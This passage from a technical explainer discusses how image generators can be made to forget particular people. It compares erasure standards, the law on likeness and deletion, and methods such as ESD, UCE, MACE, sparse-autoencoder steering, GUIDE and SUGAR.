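In work published in *Nature Communications* on 18 August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT avoided this problem by designing their generators for removal from the start. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes each generator as an ensemble of many smaller components, each trained on a different slice of the data. To find out what the generator would do without a certain image, the researchers switch off the components trained on it. The remaining components never used the image, so the removal is exact. The pictures looked about as good as those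 from conventional diffusion models trained on the same data, although the ensembles did very poorly when data was scarce.

Dai and Gifford used these generators to measure how much any one item of training data matters to a picture. They generated a picture $x$, then removed an item $u$ and generated the picture again, calling the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius:

$$r(x) = \max_u \, d(x, x_{-u})$$

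Here $x_{-u}$ is the picture without item $u$, and $d$ measures the difference between two pictures. The experiments used 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the data grew, following a power law. If the exponent were one half, a hundred times as much data would cut the radius to a tenth. The pattern persisted when the removed fraction of the data was held constant, and when 1,282 separate small models were trained to check the shortcut against real retraining.

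Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a trade writer's account of the paper, reports that the removed item was every image of one person in six of the ensembles and every image by one artist in two. The radius shrank in those cases too. With 1,336 artworks, removing everything by the fifteenth-century painter Robert Campin substantially changed a picture that resembled a work attributed to him. With 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones left a generated picture essentially unchanged.

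This doesn't show that a generator can draw a person by name without that person's photographs. The experiment takes a picture that the generator makes anyway and tests whether it would look different without a certain person's photographs. If the picture shows nobody in particular, there is no reason to expect a difference. MIT says that the decay also appeared in generators that respond to text, but neither MIT nor Kaptur describes a test in which the prompt named the person whose photographs the researchers had removed. Verma and colleagues' threshold suggests that such a test would give a different result, because a generator trained without any of a celebrity's photographs couldn't draw that celebrity by name.

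Kaptur makes a similar point about the *Mona Lisa*, which some news coverage used as an example. A model cannot render a specific painting it has no information about, but removing one file changes little because reproductions and descriptions of the painting remain in the data.

Dai and Gifford also checked how often the training image that looks most like a generated picture was actually responsible for it. As the training data grew, that frequency approached zero. A generated face's resemblance to one of the target's photographs is therefore poor evidence that the photograph caused it, and a tester can't determine whether a model meets the retraining standard by looking for resemblances. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* quotes the study's claim that tracing generated people to real people in the training data also becomes infeasible.

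Dai and Gifford conjecture that the decay occurs because many training images share the same features. If they are right, a generator's ability to draw a certain kind of nose doesn't depend on any one person who has it. This fits the second premise of the argument about general face generators, and it would mean that a developer could honour a deletion request exactly without changing any picture that the person would care about. Applying this to commercial generators is a large extrapolation, since they learn from around a billion images and still produce near-copies of training images in roughly one in a million pictures.

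### The reference standard

A generator can meet the retraining standard and still leave the person as exposed as before, and it can fail the any-input standard because of information the user supplied. The reference standard is a proposal for separating the model's contribution from the user's.

It combines two ideas from the literature on removal and suppression. Shumailov and colleagues observe that no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never having trained on it, which makes a model that never saw the target a natural baseline. Bogen and colleagues expect that regulators would judge attempts to suppress personal data partly by how difficult it is to extract the data afterwards, which suggests measuring effort. Putting these together, let $s_M(I, b)$ be the highest success rate that a user can reach with model $M$, starting with information $I$ about the target and spending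 effort $b$, such as a number of generated pictures or hours of fine-tuning. With $R$ as the reference model, the standard is

$$s_M(I, b) \le s_R(I, b) + \delta \quad \text{for all } I \text{ and } b$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\delta$ is two percentage points. With only the name, users get a likeness in 1% of pictures from the altered model and 0% from the reference model. With one photograph, they get 70% from both. The altered model passes so far, but then an expert starts with the name, spends a day adjusting the model's inputs, and reaches 40% with the altered model and only 5% with the reference model. The altered model fails, and the 35-point gap measures its residual knowledge. This is why the comparison has to cover determined users as well as casual ones.

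The standard has the advantage of requiring a developer to undo only the effects of its own training. It is also one-sided, because a model that refuses to draw the target even from a photograph would pass. The retraining standard would count that refusal as a departure from how the retrained model behaves.

Meeting the standard is little comfort to the target. As generators get better at copying a face from one photograph, the reference model improves too, and the standard allows the altered model to improve with it. A service that accepts photographs therefore needs a consent rule or a filter in addition to the standard.

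Choosing the reference model is also difficult, because a developer could hide residual knowledge by comparing the altered model with one that is unusually good at faces. A "comparable" model therefore has to have the same design, amount of training and data, except for the target's pictures. Building one raises the same problems of cost and of finding those pictures. A cheaper substitute is to choose people who are certainly absent from the training data, give testers the same kind of information about them as about the target, and see how easily the altered model can draw them. This assumes that those people are about as easy to draw as the target would be for a model that had never seen the target.

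### Five hard cases

Cases that rarely come up in experiments show how much the standards differ. The table assumes a general face generator without an output filter.

| Case | Name | Any-input | Retraining | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's identical twin is in the data under the twin's own name | Can pass | Fails | Can pass | Can pass |
| A professional impersonator stays in the data | Fails if captions give the target's name | Fails | Passes if only the target's own photographs count | Depends on what the reference model saw |
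| A private person appears in one training image | Passes before any erasure | Fails | Fails until the developer removes the image | Passes unless the model memorised the image |
| The person was never in the data | Passes | Fails | Passes automatically | Passes automatically |
| A user supplies a photograph | Does not apply | Fails | Can pass | Passes if the reference model does as well |

The clearest objection to the any-input standard is the case of twins. Friends of one twin may well mistake a picture of the other for the person they know, so a developer could meet the standard only by erasing both. One twin could then block pictures that the other had agreed to. The other standards allow the generator to keep drawing the twin who did not ask for erasure.

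Impersonators are harder to deal with because their job is to produce the target's likeness. Bogen and colleagues describe a close parallel. The image generator CommonCanvas learned only from pictures with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World. Similarly, a generator that learned from no photographs of a singer but from many of the singer's tribute acts could presumably draw the singer. Its developer could claim to have met the retraining standard even though the singer would see no difference.

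"Never trained on the target" should rule out pictures captioned as the target, whoever is in them, because they teach the model to connect the name with the likeness. Pictures captioned with the impersonator's own name could stay, as the twin's do. A user could still get the likeness by typing the impersonator's name, but preventing that would mean erasing someone for resembling a celebrity. The same rule can determine which pictures the reference model may be trained on.

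A private person who appears in a single training image has the weakest technical case for erasure, though perhaps the strongest moral one. A model needs far more than one image to learn to depict someone by name, and Dai and Gifford's results suggest that removing that image would change almost nothing. The exception is when a model has memorised the image and can reproduce it almost exactly, but this mostly happens with images that appear many times in the data. Only the retraining standard requires removing the image.

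A model has nothing to erase about someone who was never in its training data. This may have been true of most of the people whom Meta's Muse Image could draw from their Instagram accounts, and only the any-input standard gives them any protection. When a user supplies a photograph, the model needs only the ability to draw faces, because the photograph shows it the person's face. The reference standard still has some use in these cases, because an altered model would fail it by needing only one blurry photograph where the reference model needed ten good ones.

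### What the law asks

Different laws come close to different standards. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have organisations delete their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as the public interest. Bogen and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as data, which would make it similar to the retraining standard. They add that this reading is debatable, and that requiring a whole model to be deleted at one person's request would probably be an extreme interpretation.

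European courts have also accepted something closer to the name standard. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when Google grants a request to remove links from its search results, it must prevent or at least seriously discourage people in EU countries from finding those links by searching for the person's name. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. A developer who blocks a name but leaves the target's face in the weights is doing something similar.

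In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in an opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it is insignificant, allowing for the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This test takes effort into account, as the reference standard does, but it has no baseline model to show which information came from the person's data.

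American proposals focus on the finished picture. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone, living or dead, a right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as the individual's voice or likeness. Under this test, it doesn't matter how the generator learned the face, so a likeness derived from an impersonator or an uploaded photograph could qualify. The any-input standard uses a similar idea of likeness. The definition doesn't say who must be able to identify the person, although a friend and a stranger can easily disagree.

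The bill would not, however, require general image generators to meet any standard of erasure. It mainly targets those who knowingly publish unauthorised replicas. A tool's distributor would be liable only if the tool is primarily designed to replicate a "specifically identified individual", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A general image generator would normally meet none of these conditions, but a LoRA file made to add one actress to Stable Diffusion would fit them well.

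The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 18 June, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 30 September. The law firm CMS (2026) counts this as the bill's fourth version in roughly three years and notes that the British government is also considering a right over one's digital likeness.

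The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) lists eight states with laws on digital replicas: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Some of these laws mainly protect performers, celebrities or the dead, while others cover any identifiable person, so a private individual's protection depends on the state.

Older American cases went further and found that a person could be identified without a recognisable face. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), a cigarette advertisement showed a racing driver's car, but the driver's features were not visible. The company had changed the car's number and kept its distinctive markings. Some viewers recognised the car and inferred who was driving, and a federal appeals court allowed the driver's claim to proceed.

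In *White v. Samsung Electronics America* (1992), the same court considered a Samsung advertisement that showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show that Vanna White co-hosted. The court held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the California statute, but that she could still sue under the state's judge-made right of publicity because the advertisement as a whole evoked her identity.

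The robot would not meet the NO FAKES definition either, since it was neither computer-generated nor a highly realistic depiction of White. But a court applying *White* could find that a generated picture uses someone's identity if it shows a stranger wearing that person's usual clothes in their usual setting, even if a face-recognition network found no match.

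## Breaking the link between a name and a face

Most erasure methods aim at the name standard, whether or not their inventors say so. An engineer can modify the text encoder or the cross-attention layers so that the name "Brad Pitt" no longer produces his face. The rest of the network can stay unchanged, including whatever it uses to draw that face.

### Early methods: ESD, UCE and MACE

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains a generator to steer away from a concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needed no photographs for this, because the generator's own knowledge of the concept supplies the training material. They made two copies of the model, froze one and trained the other. The trained copy partly generates a picture from the concept's name. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture with the name ($\epsilon_c$)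 and with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the program combines the two estimates into a goal:

$$\epsilon_{\text{goal}} = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between this goal and the estimate the trained copy makes when given the name, $\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{goal}}\|^2$. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.

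The training target is the guidance formula with its sign reversed. If the frozen copy estimates 0.5 with the name and 0.2 without it, an $\eta$ of 1 gives a target of 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. If a user then types the name at a guidance strength of 3, and the estimate for the empty prompt is still 0.2, the program computes 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7, whereas the original model would have given 1.1.

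The formula comes from a rule about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a picture $x$ to become less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

A noise estimate is, up to a scaling factor, the slope of the log-probability, and Bayes' rule turns the division into the subtraction in the goal. ESD's rule doesn't specify who should appear instead of the target. Moving away from a person in face space leads to their anti-face, so in principle ESD's pictures could still contain information about the person.

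The results depend on which weights the engineer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which respond to the words of the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network, which contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x mainly affected prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed some of his traits from pictures in other artists' styles. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity. By the same reasoning, ESD-x is the natural choice for blocking a person's name.

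UCE does without training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new versions of the two cross-attention matrices that produce keys and values. The calculation needs a set $E$ of concepts to edit, a replacement $c_i^*$ for each, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. Researchers call the replacement an anchor. For a person, it might be "a man" or "an actor". If $W^{\text{old}}$ is one of the original matrices, the new matrix $W$ minimises

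$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the target's token vector produce the anchor's key or value, and the second keeps the outputs for preserved concepts where they were. Because each term is the square of a linear expression, the minimum has an exact formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}} c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

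The edit takes less than a minute. In a simplified example, each token vector has two numbers and one row of the matrix is (10, 5). The row's output is 10 for the target's name, (1, 0), and also 6 + 4 = 10 for a preserved celebrity at (0.6, 0.8). If the anchor's output is 4, the new row has to give 4 for the target and still give 10 for the preserved celebrity, which (4, 9.5) does. But the output for a third person at (0.8, 0.6), who is not on the preserved list, drops from 11 to 8.9.

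Real vectors of 768 numbers leave more room to satisfy every demand, but that room is still limited. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists' styles from Stable Diffusion, each time preserving the rest of the 1,000. The model's pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before when 100 styles were erased, but picture quality fell sharply at 500.

MACE, from 2024, deals with a gap that UCE leaves open, which is that the words around a name also carry some of its information. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, demonstrated this with "puppy". They replaced the word's vector with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. Their method has three stages:

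1. A formula like UCE's changes the matrices so that the surrounding words lose their trace of the target. For example, "walking" in "Bill Clinton walking" could get the key that it has in "a person walking". The name's own key stays the same at this stage.
2. For each target, a small LoRA correction weakens the name itself. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation tool marks where the target appears in each. Training then shrinks the attention that those areas pay to the name.
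3. Another formula combines all the corrections into one pair of matrices per layer.

The objective in the second stage is

$$\min \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l} \|A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M\|_F^2$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens in the name, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the map of attention weights for token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $M$ is the marked area. Multiplying the two keeps only the attention inside that area. Lu and colleagues concentrate this training on the later denoising steps. A portrait of Paul Walker and one of Paul Wesley start from much the same vague outline, and the model settles on one face only as it fills in details, so changing the early steps would affect every Paul.

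In the third stage, the combined matrix $W^*$ has to reproduce what each correction does to its own target's vectors, while preserving other concepts:

$$\min_{W^*} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \|W^* e_j - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e_j\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{p} \|W^* e_p - W e_p\|^2$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ the result of the first stage, $\Delta W_i$ the correction for target $i$, $e_j$ a vector connected with that target, and $e_p$ a vector to preserve.

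Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. The GIPHY detector recognised them in 96.48% of the original model's pictures and 4.31% of the edited model's. The first stage alone lowered the rate to 67.79%, so most of the reduction came later, from weakening the names themselves. If the final rate were the same for every celebrity, a batch of 50 pictures of one of them would still have an 89% chance of including at least one that the detector recognised.

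A low recognition rate can also mean that the model has stopped drawing faces. Lu and colleagues found that ESD erased the celebrities effectively, but that a smaller share of its pictures contained a face. They tested synonyms mainly for objects, such as "airplane", because synonyms for celebrities are less precise. The 4.31% is therefore evidence about the celebrities' names, but only weak evidence about nicknames or descriptions.

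### Names in context

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have adapted these methods to newer generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that UCE works with any design whose cross-attention uses linear projections. It also reports that MACE doesn't suit autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, because MACE relies on a diffusion model's denoising schedule. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD for flow-matching models, which predict a velocity (a direction of movement) where older diffusion models predict noise. This version also penalises attention to the target's tokens, much as MACE does. *Empty SPACE* (2026) replaces UCE's single calculation with a series of updates that leave many matrix entries at zero.

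Distillation creates another difficulty. Developers increasingly distil their generators, training a faster model to do in two to eight steps what the original did in 50 or more. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested older methods on two such models, using Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt as targets. ESD and UCE reduced the GIPHY detector's recognition of the targets to 0% in every case, but the models also lost most other celebrities' likenesses.

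The paper's own method trains the model on pairs of pictures, one showing the target and the other an edited copy with the same layout but without the target. The model learns to prefer the edited copy when given the target's name. Training compares the model's predictions at neighbouring steps, because the usual training signal doesn't suit a model that determines the picture so early. Recognition of Jolie fell from 60.94% to 0% in one model, but only from 79.69% to 18.75% in the other.

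The methods so far mostly identify the target during training by a name or a fixed phrase such as "a photo of Barack Obama". In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too narrow, because the text encoder gives a name a different vector in every sentence. To show that a concept doesn't depend on one exact vector, they added random noise to the vectors for "a photo of Church". With a noise ratio of 0.3, a classifier still ranked "church" in its top five guesses for 91% of the resulting pictures. They ran this test on objects, not people.

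They also argue that training on the bare name makes it unclear what to remove. A model prompted with "Barack Obama" may draw a suit and an American flag as well as his face. If training replaces the whole picture with a neutral anchor, it also targets the suit and the flag.

Their remedy is to put the same context on both sides of the comparison. Language models write everyday phrases for each celebrity, such as "Henry Cavill waving". The training procedure pairs each phrase with a copy in which an anchor replaces the name. If $c$ is the context, $c_e$ the name and $c_a$ the anchor, the objective is

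$$\min_{\theta'} \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c + c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c + c_a)\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the altered one. Some versions add a term that preserves other concepts. Since the waving appears on both sides, the only difference left to learn is the person.

This doesn't work directly for UCE, which edits matrices without using images. Its target would include the vectors of the context words, so it would damage those words too. Pham and colleagues instead use a blend that is 99.9% the name's own vectors and the rest "a man" or "an actor", and they add those general terms to the preserved list. Using more of the general terms erased the celebrities slightly better but badly damaged everything else.

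They added their technique to ESD, UCE and three later methods (AP, AGE and ACE) and erased ten celebrities at once, including Margot Robbie, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The 2,000 test prompts had eight levels of complexity, from just the name to scenes with other people, and included close-ups and full-body shots. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rated how closely the pictures resembled the targets on a scale of 0 to 100.

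| Method | Resemblance, fixed name | Resemblance, names in context |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 | 5.50 |
| UCE | 4.48 | 2.83 |
| AP | 13.55 | 6.10 |
| AGE | 18.84 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 | 13.53 |

Resemblance fell by between a third and just over half for all five methods. This is good evidence that varied wording helps, since people rarely type a bare name. A model rated the resemblance, though, so people who know the celebrities might not have agreed. Every level of the test also used the celebrity's name. Pham and colleagues made the block on the name more thorough, but a user could still try to reach the face without it.

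### Sparse autoencoders

Other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and edit its internal activations while it runs. It is hard to know which numbers to change. Each of the 768 numbers in a token vector helps represent many things, so no single number stands for Barack Obama.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses such a vector as a few active features out of many. In the version that matters most here, its two halves are

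$$z = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b)), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The encoder takes a vector $h$ and computes a much longer list of features. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest few. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ of the original vector from those few, and training reduces the error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and some end up matching things people have words for. The decoder adds up one fixed vector per feature, multiplied by how active the feature is, so an engineer who reduces a feature knows exactly how the vector's 768 numbers will change.

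*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) attached autoencoders to the denoising network, just after its cross-attention blocks. To score each feature for a concept, they took its share of all activity when the picture contained the concept and subtracted its share when the picture didn't. During generation, they multiplied the highest-scoring features by a negative number whenever those features were unusually active. Erasing an object took about two features on average. They tested 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, but no people.

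*SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that SAeUron's autoencoder learns without labels, so one concept may be spread over several features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that separates the features by concept.

Concept Steerers, a 2025 method by Dahye Kim and Deepti Ghadiyaram, attaches the autoencoder to the text encoder. It finds a direction for the concept and subtracts the same amount of it from every token vector in every prompt, so a strength high enough to remove the target can also distort words that have little to do with it.

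### Counterfactual Feature Steering

Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, tried to fix this by making the correction depend on the token. They trained one autoencoder on the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, using 4,000 prompts that named 100 celebrities. Training took about two hours, and they reused the autoencoder for eight targets: the politicians Joe Biden and Barack Obama, the businessmen Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and the actors Scarlett Johansson and Bradley Cooper.

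For each target, they split the prompts into a forget set, which contains the name, and a retain set, which doesn't. At every token position $t$, they calculate each feature's average activity in the forget set ($\mu^f_{ti}$) and the retain set ($\mu^r_{ti}$), along with the standard deviations $\sigma^f_{ti}$ and $\sigma^r_{ti}$. Feature $i$ then gets the score

$$S_i = \frac{\overline{\mu^f_{ti} - \lambda_r\,\mu^r_{ti}}}{\overline{\sigma^f_{ti} + \sigma^r_{ti}} + \varepsilon}$$

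where the bars denote averages over token positions and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score favours features that are active when the name appears and whose activity is steady. The researchers keep the 48 highest-scoring features.

They set $\lambda_r$ to 0.1, so the contrast is weak. A feature that averages 2.0 with the name and 0.5 without it, and whose standard deviations add up to 0.6, scores (2.0 − 0.05) / 0.6 = 3.25. With the same standard deviations, a feature for "portrait" that averages 2.0 in both sets scores (2.0 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 3.0, almost as much, although it has nothing to do with the target.

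The next step removes such features. The researchers subtract the retain average from the forget average for the selected features, set all others to zero, and scale the result to a length of 1:

$$d_t = \mu^f_t - \mu^r_t, \qquad \hat d_t = \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|}$$

The "portrait" feature contributes 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 to this direction, which is probably why the number of features matters so much. In a test on Musk with 20 features, the method scored 0.000 on the researchers' overall measure for every $\lambda_r$ from 0.1 to 0.8, but 0.360 when $\lambda_r$ was 1 and shared features dropped out of the ranking. With 48 features, it scored 0.375 at the weak setting.

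When a user types a prompt, the program computes how far each token lies in the target's direction, counting from the retain average:

$$\alpha_t = \max\big((z_t - \mu^r_t)\cdot \hat d_t,\ 0\big)$$

It then removes that amount, multiplied by a strength $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t^{\text{new}} = z_t - s\,\alpha_t\,\hat d_t$$

Suppose there are only two features. At a certain position, the retain average is (1, 1) and the forget average is (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the target's direction is (0.6, 0.8). A user types the target's name, and the token at that position has features (5, 4). Measured from the retain average, this is (4, 3), and its component in the target's direction is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. At full strength, the program subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), which leaves (2.12, 0.16).

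The new point is offset from the retain average by (1.12, −0.84). Since 1.12 × 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.8 = 0, the offset has no component in the target's direction, and the token is now exactly on the boundary of the retained side. Subtracting a fixed 10 units, as a method with a uniform strength might, would have moved it to (−1, −4), far past the boundary. A token at (0.5, 1) is already on the retained side, since its component is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, so it stays where it is.

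After the correction, the token in the example is still 1.4 units from the retain average, at right angles to the target's direction, so anything specific to the target that lies along other directions survives. The directions are also calculated separately for each position because the name is expected to appear in similar places, so a long prompt with the name near the end might get a weaker correction.

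Finally, the program translates the change back into the text encoder's 768 numbers and adds it to the original vector. It does this once per prompt, and the denoising network then runs as usual.

Shivam and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder was necessary by applying the same projection directly to the text encoder's numbers. They compared the two versions mainly by the Adjacency-Weighted Unlearning Score, which is the drop in the match between picture and prompt for the target minus the drop for other prompts.

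| Measure | With autoencoder | Without autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of the target (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Overall score (higher is better) | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Other people's facial similarity, before and after (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The version without the autoencoder erased the target slightly better and had the higher overall score, but the version with it changed other people's faces less. This supports a claim that the autoencoder improves selectivity, but not erasure, and the researchers say much the same. With each method at full strength, Counterfactual Feature Steering also reduced the target's match less (0.306) than SAeUron (0.450) or Concept Steerers (0.479), but those two did far more damage to other prompts.

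The match between picture and prompt can fall because the background changed, so the researchers also compared faces. They measured ArcFace similarity between the target's face before and after the edit and got an average of 0.160. The "before" faces came from the generator, not from real photographs, and for some targets the original model's pictures scored no higher than about 0.15 against each other. For those people, a low score after the edit is little evidence that the edit worked. The software found no face in 20.8% of the pictures of targets made after the edit.

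### What the edit removes

The ArcFace result shows that the model draws a different face when prompted with the target's name. This would happen if the model had lost the face, but also if it had lost only the link between the name and the face. More prompts containing the name cannot distinguish these cases.

The design of Counterfactual Feature Steering strongly suggests that it breaks the link between a name and a face. Its autoencoder was trained only on the text encoder's responses to prompts, so it had no pictures to learn faces from. The method leaves the denoising network, which draws the faces, unchanged. For Musk, the feature's signal was concentrated on the tokens of his name and stayed low on words about style and composition. The feature also responded, though more weakly, to descriptions such as "CEO of Tesla", so it covers more than the spelling of his name.

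The way this layer arranges people is further evidence. When Shivam and colleagues compared the vectors for 100 celebrities' names, Barack Obama's nearest neighbour was Michelle Obama, followed by Joe Biden, Kerry Washington and David Cameron. The names seem to be arranged by surname, marriage and profession, not by facial resemblance. The researchers describe their method as removing an identity, but their evidence concerns a feature for the name and its associations, not for the face.

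The same doubt applies to UCE, MACE and ESD-x, since they change only the layers that connect the prompt to the image. ESD-u changes layers that don't use the prompt. Erasing Van Gogh's style with it also removed his traits from other artists' pictures, which suggests that it removed something visual. An equally broad edit to erase a person might remove features that many other faces share.

SAeUron's features are also more likely to represent something visual. Cywiński and Deja could identify objects from features they had collected in the part of the process that ignores the prompt, so those features cannot simply reflect a word in the prompt. Nobody has shown that the same approach isolates one person's face. When Shivam and colleagues tried SAeUron on their celebrities, it altered the pictures of most targets so severely that ArcFace could no longer find a face.

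The methods also differ in how easily a user can undo them. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", the 2023 paper that introduced ESD, says the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Because ESD changes the weights, a user can't simply switch the erasure off, but the weights may still contain the face. Shivam and colleagues claim less for Counterfactual Feature Steering. They intend it for companies that run the model on their own servers, and say it is "not a tamper-resistant removal mechanism" for anyone who controls the code. Such a person could skip the correction and get back the original generator, which would again produce the target's face from their name.

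## Replacing one face with another inside the generator

When a generator takes a photograph of a person as input, engineers have no name to block. *Reverse Personalization* (2026) points out that editing a model's attention weights has a negligible effect if the model holds no representation of the person. In such a generator, a person corresponds to a small region in a continuous space of faces, and the user's photograph determines which point the generator draws. Engineers can't delete the region, because the network will draw something for every point in the space, but they can retrain the network to draw someone else there. They then have to choose who that should be.

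### Past the average face

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, introduced this approach with a method called GUIDE. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture in a single pass. A separate inversion network does the reverse and finds the code that roughly reproduces a given photograph. Together, the two networks can copy people who were never in the training data, so GUIDE is meant to erase anyone, using one photograph:

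1. The inversion network turns the photograph into a latent code, $w_u$.
2. The program calculates the code of an anchor, $w_t$.
3. Training alters the generator until $w_u$ produces the face that the original generator draws from $w_t$.

Seo and colleagues first considered using the average face as the anchor. This works poorly for people who already look average, because their faces barely have to change. GUIDE therefore continues past the average and out the other side:

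$$w_t = \bar w - d\,\frac{w_u - \bar w}{\|w_u - \bar w\|}$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average code and $d$ is a fixed distance, set to 30. If codes had only two numbers, with the average at (0, 0) and the target at (6, 8), the target's direction would be (0.6, 0.8) and the anchor would be at (−18, −24). The anchor is on the same line as the target's anti-face, but always 30 units from the average, however distinctive the target is. At 50 units or more, the anchor faces tended to break down.

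The simple baseline that Seo and colleagues built for comparison with GUIDE replaces each person's face with a fixed average face. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly describes GUIDE as doing this.

Training uses three loss terms. The local term compares the altered generator's picture of the target, $\hat x_u$, with the anchor's picture, $\hat x_t$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{local}} = 0.01\,\mathcal L_2(F_u, F_t) + \mathcal L_{\text{per}}(\hat x_u, \hat x_t) + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{id}}(\hat x_u, \hat x_t)$$

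The first part compares the generator's internal features, the second the general look of the pictures, and the third their face embeddings. The adjacency term makes the same comparison for two random points within 15 units of the target's code, each paired with the point at the same offset from the anchor. The global term takes two random codes from elsewhere and penalises any change in the pictures they produce.

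Seo and colleagues tested GUIDE on celebrities from CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs that the generator had not been trained on. They used a recognition network similar to ArcFace to compare the faces generated from the same code before and after the erasure. The mean similarity was 0.12 with the average face as the anchor and 0.03 with GUIDE.

The generator was not trained on images of these celebrities, so there was no effect of their images for GUIDE to remove. GUIDE stops a general face generator from drawing some of the faces it could draw before, which is a step towards the any-input standard but has little to do with the retraining standard.

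### A surrogate for each person

GUIDE copes badly with many requests. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to erase 50 people from the same GAN, the similarity between other people's faces before and after fell to 0.01, so almost everybody had turned into someone else. Their own method, SUGAR, gives each target a personal surrogate. A small network $T$ chooses the direction in which the surrogate lies from the average:

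$$w_t = \bar w - d\,\frac{T(w_u - \bar w)}{\|T(w_u - \bar w)\|}$$

The researchers train $T$ to keep the generator's internal features close to the target's while changing the picture's appearance and face embedding. The surrogate therefore tends to share the target's broad appearance. A larger $d$ preserves more of the target's features, so a developer can use $d$ to set how much resemblance to allow.

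SUGAR also protects the faces around each target. It estimates how strongly those faces depend on each weight $\theta_i$, records this as $F_i$, and adds a penalty for moving the weight from its original value $\theta_i^*$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ewc}} = \tfrac12 \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

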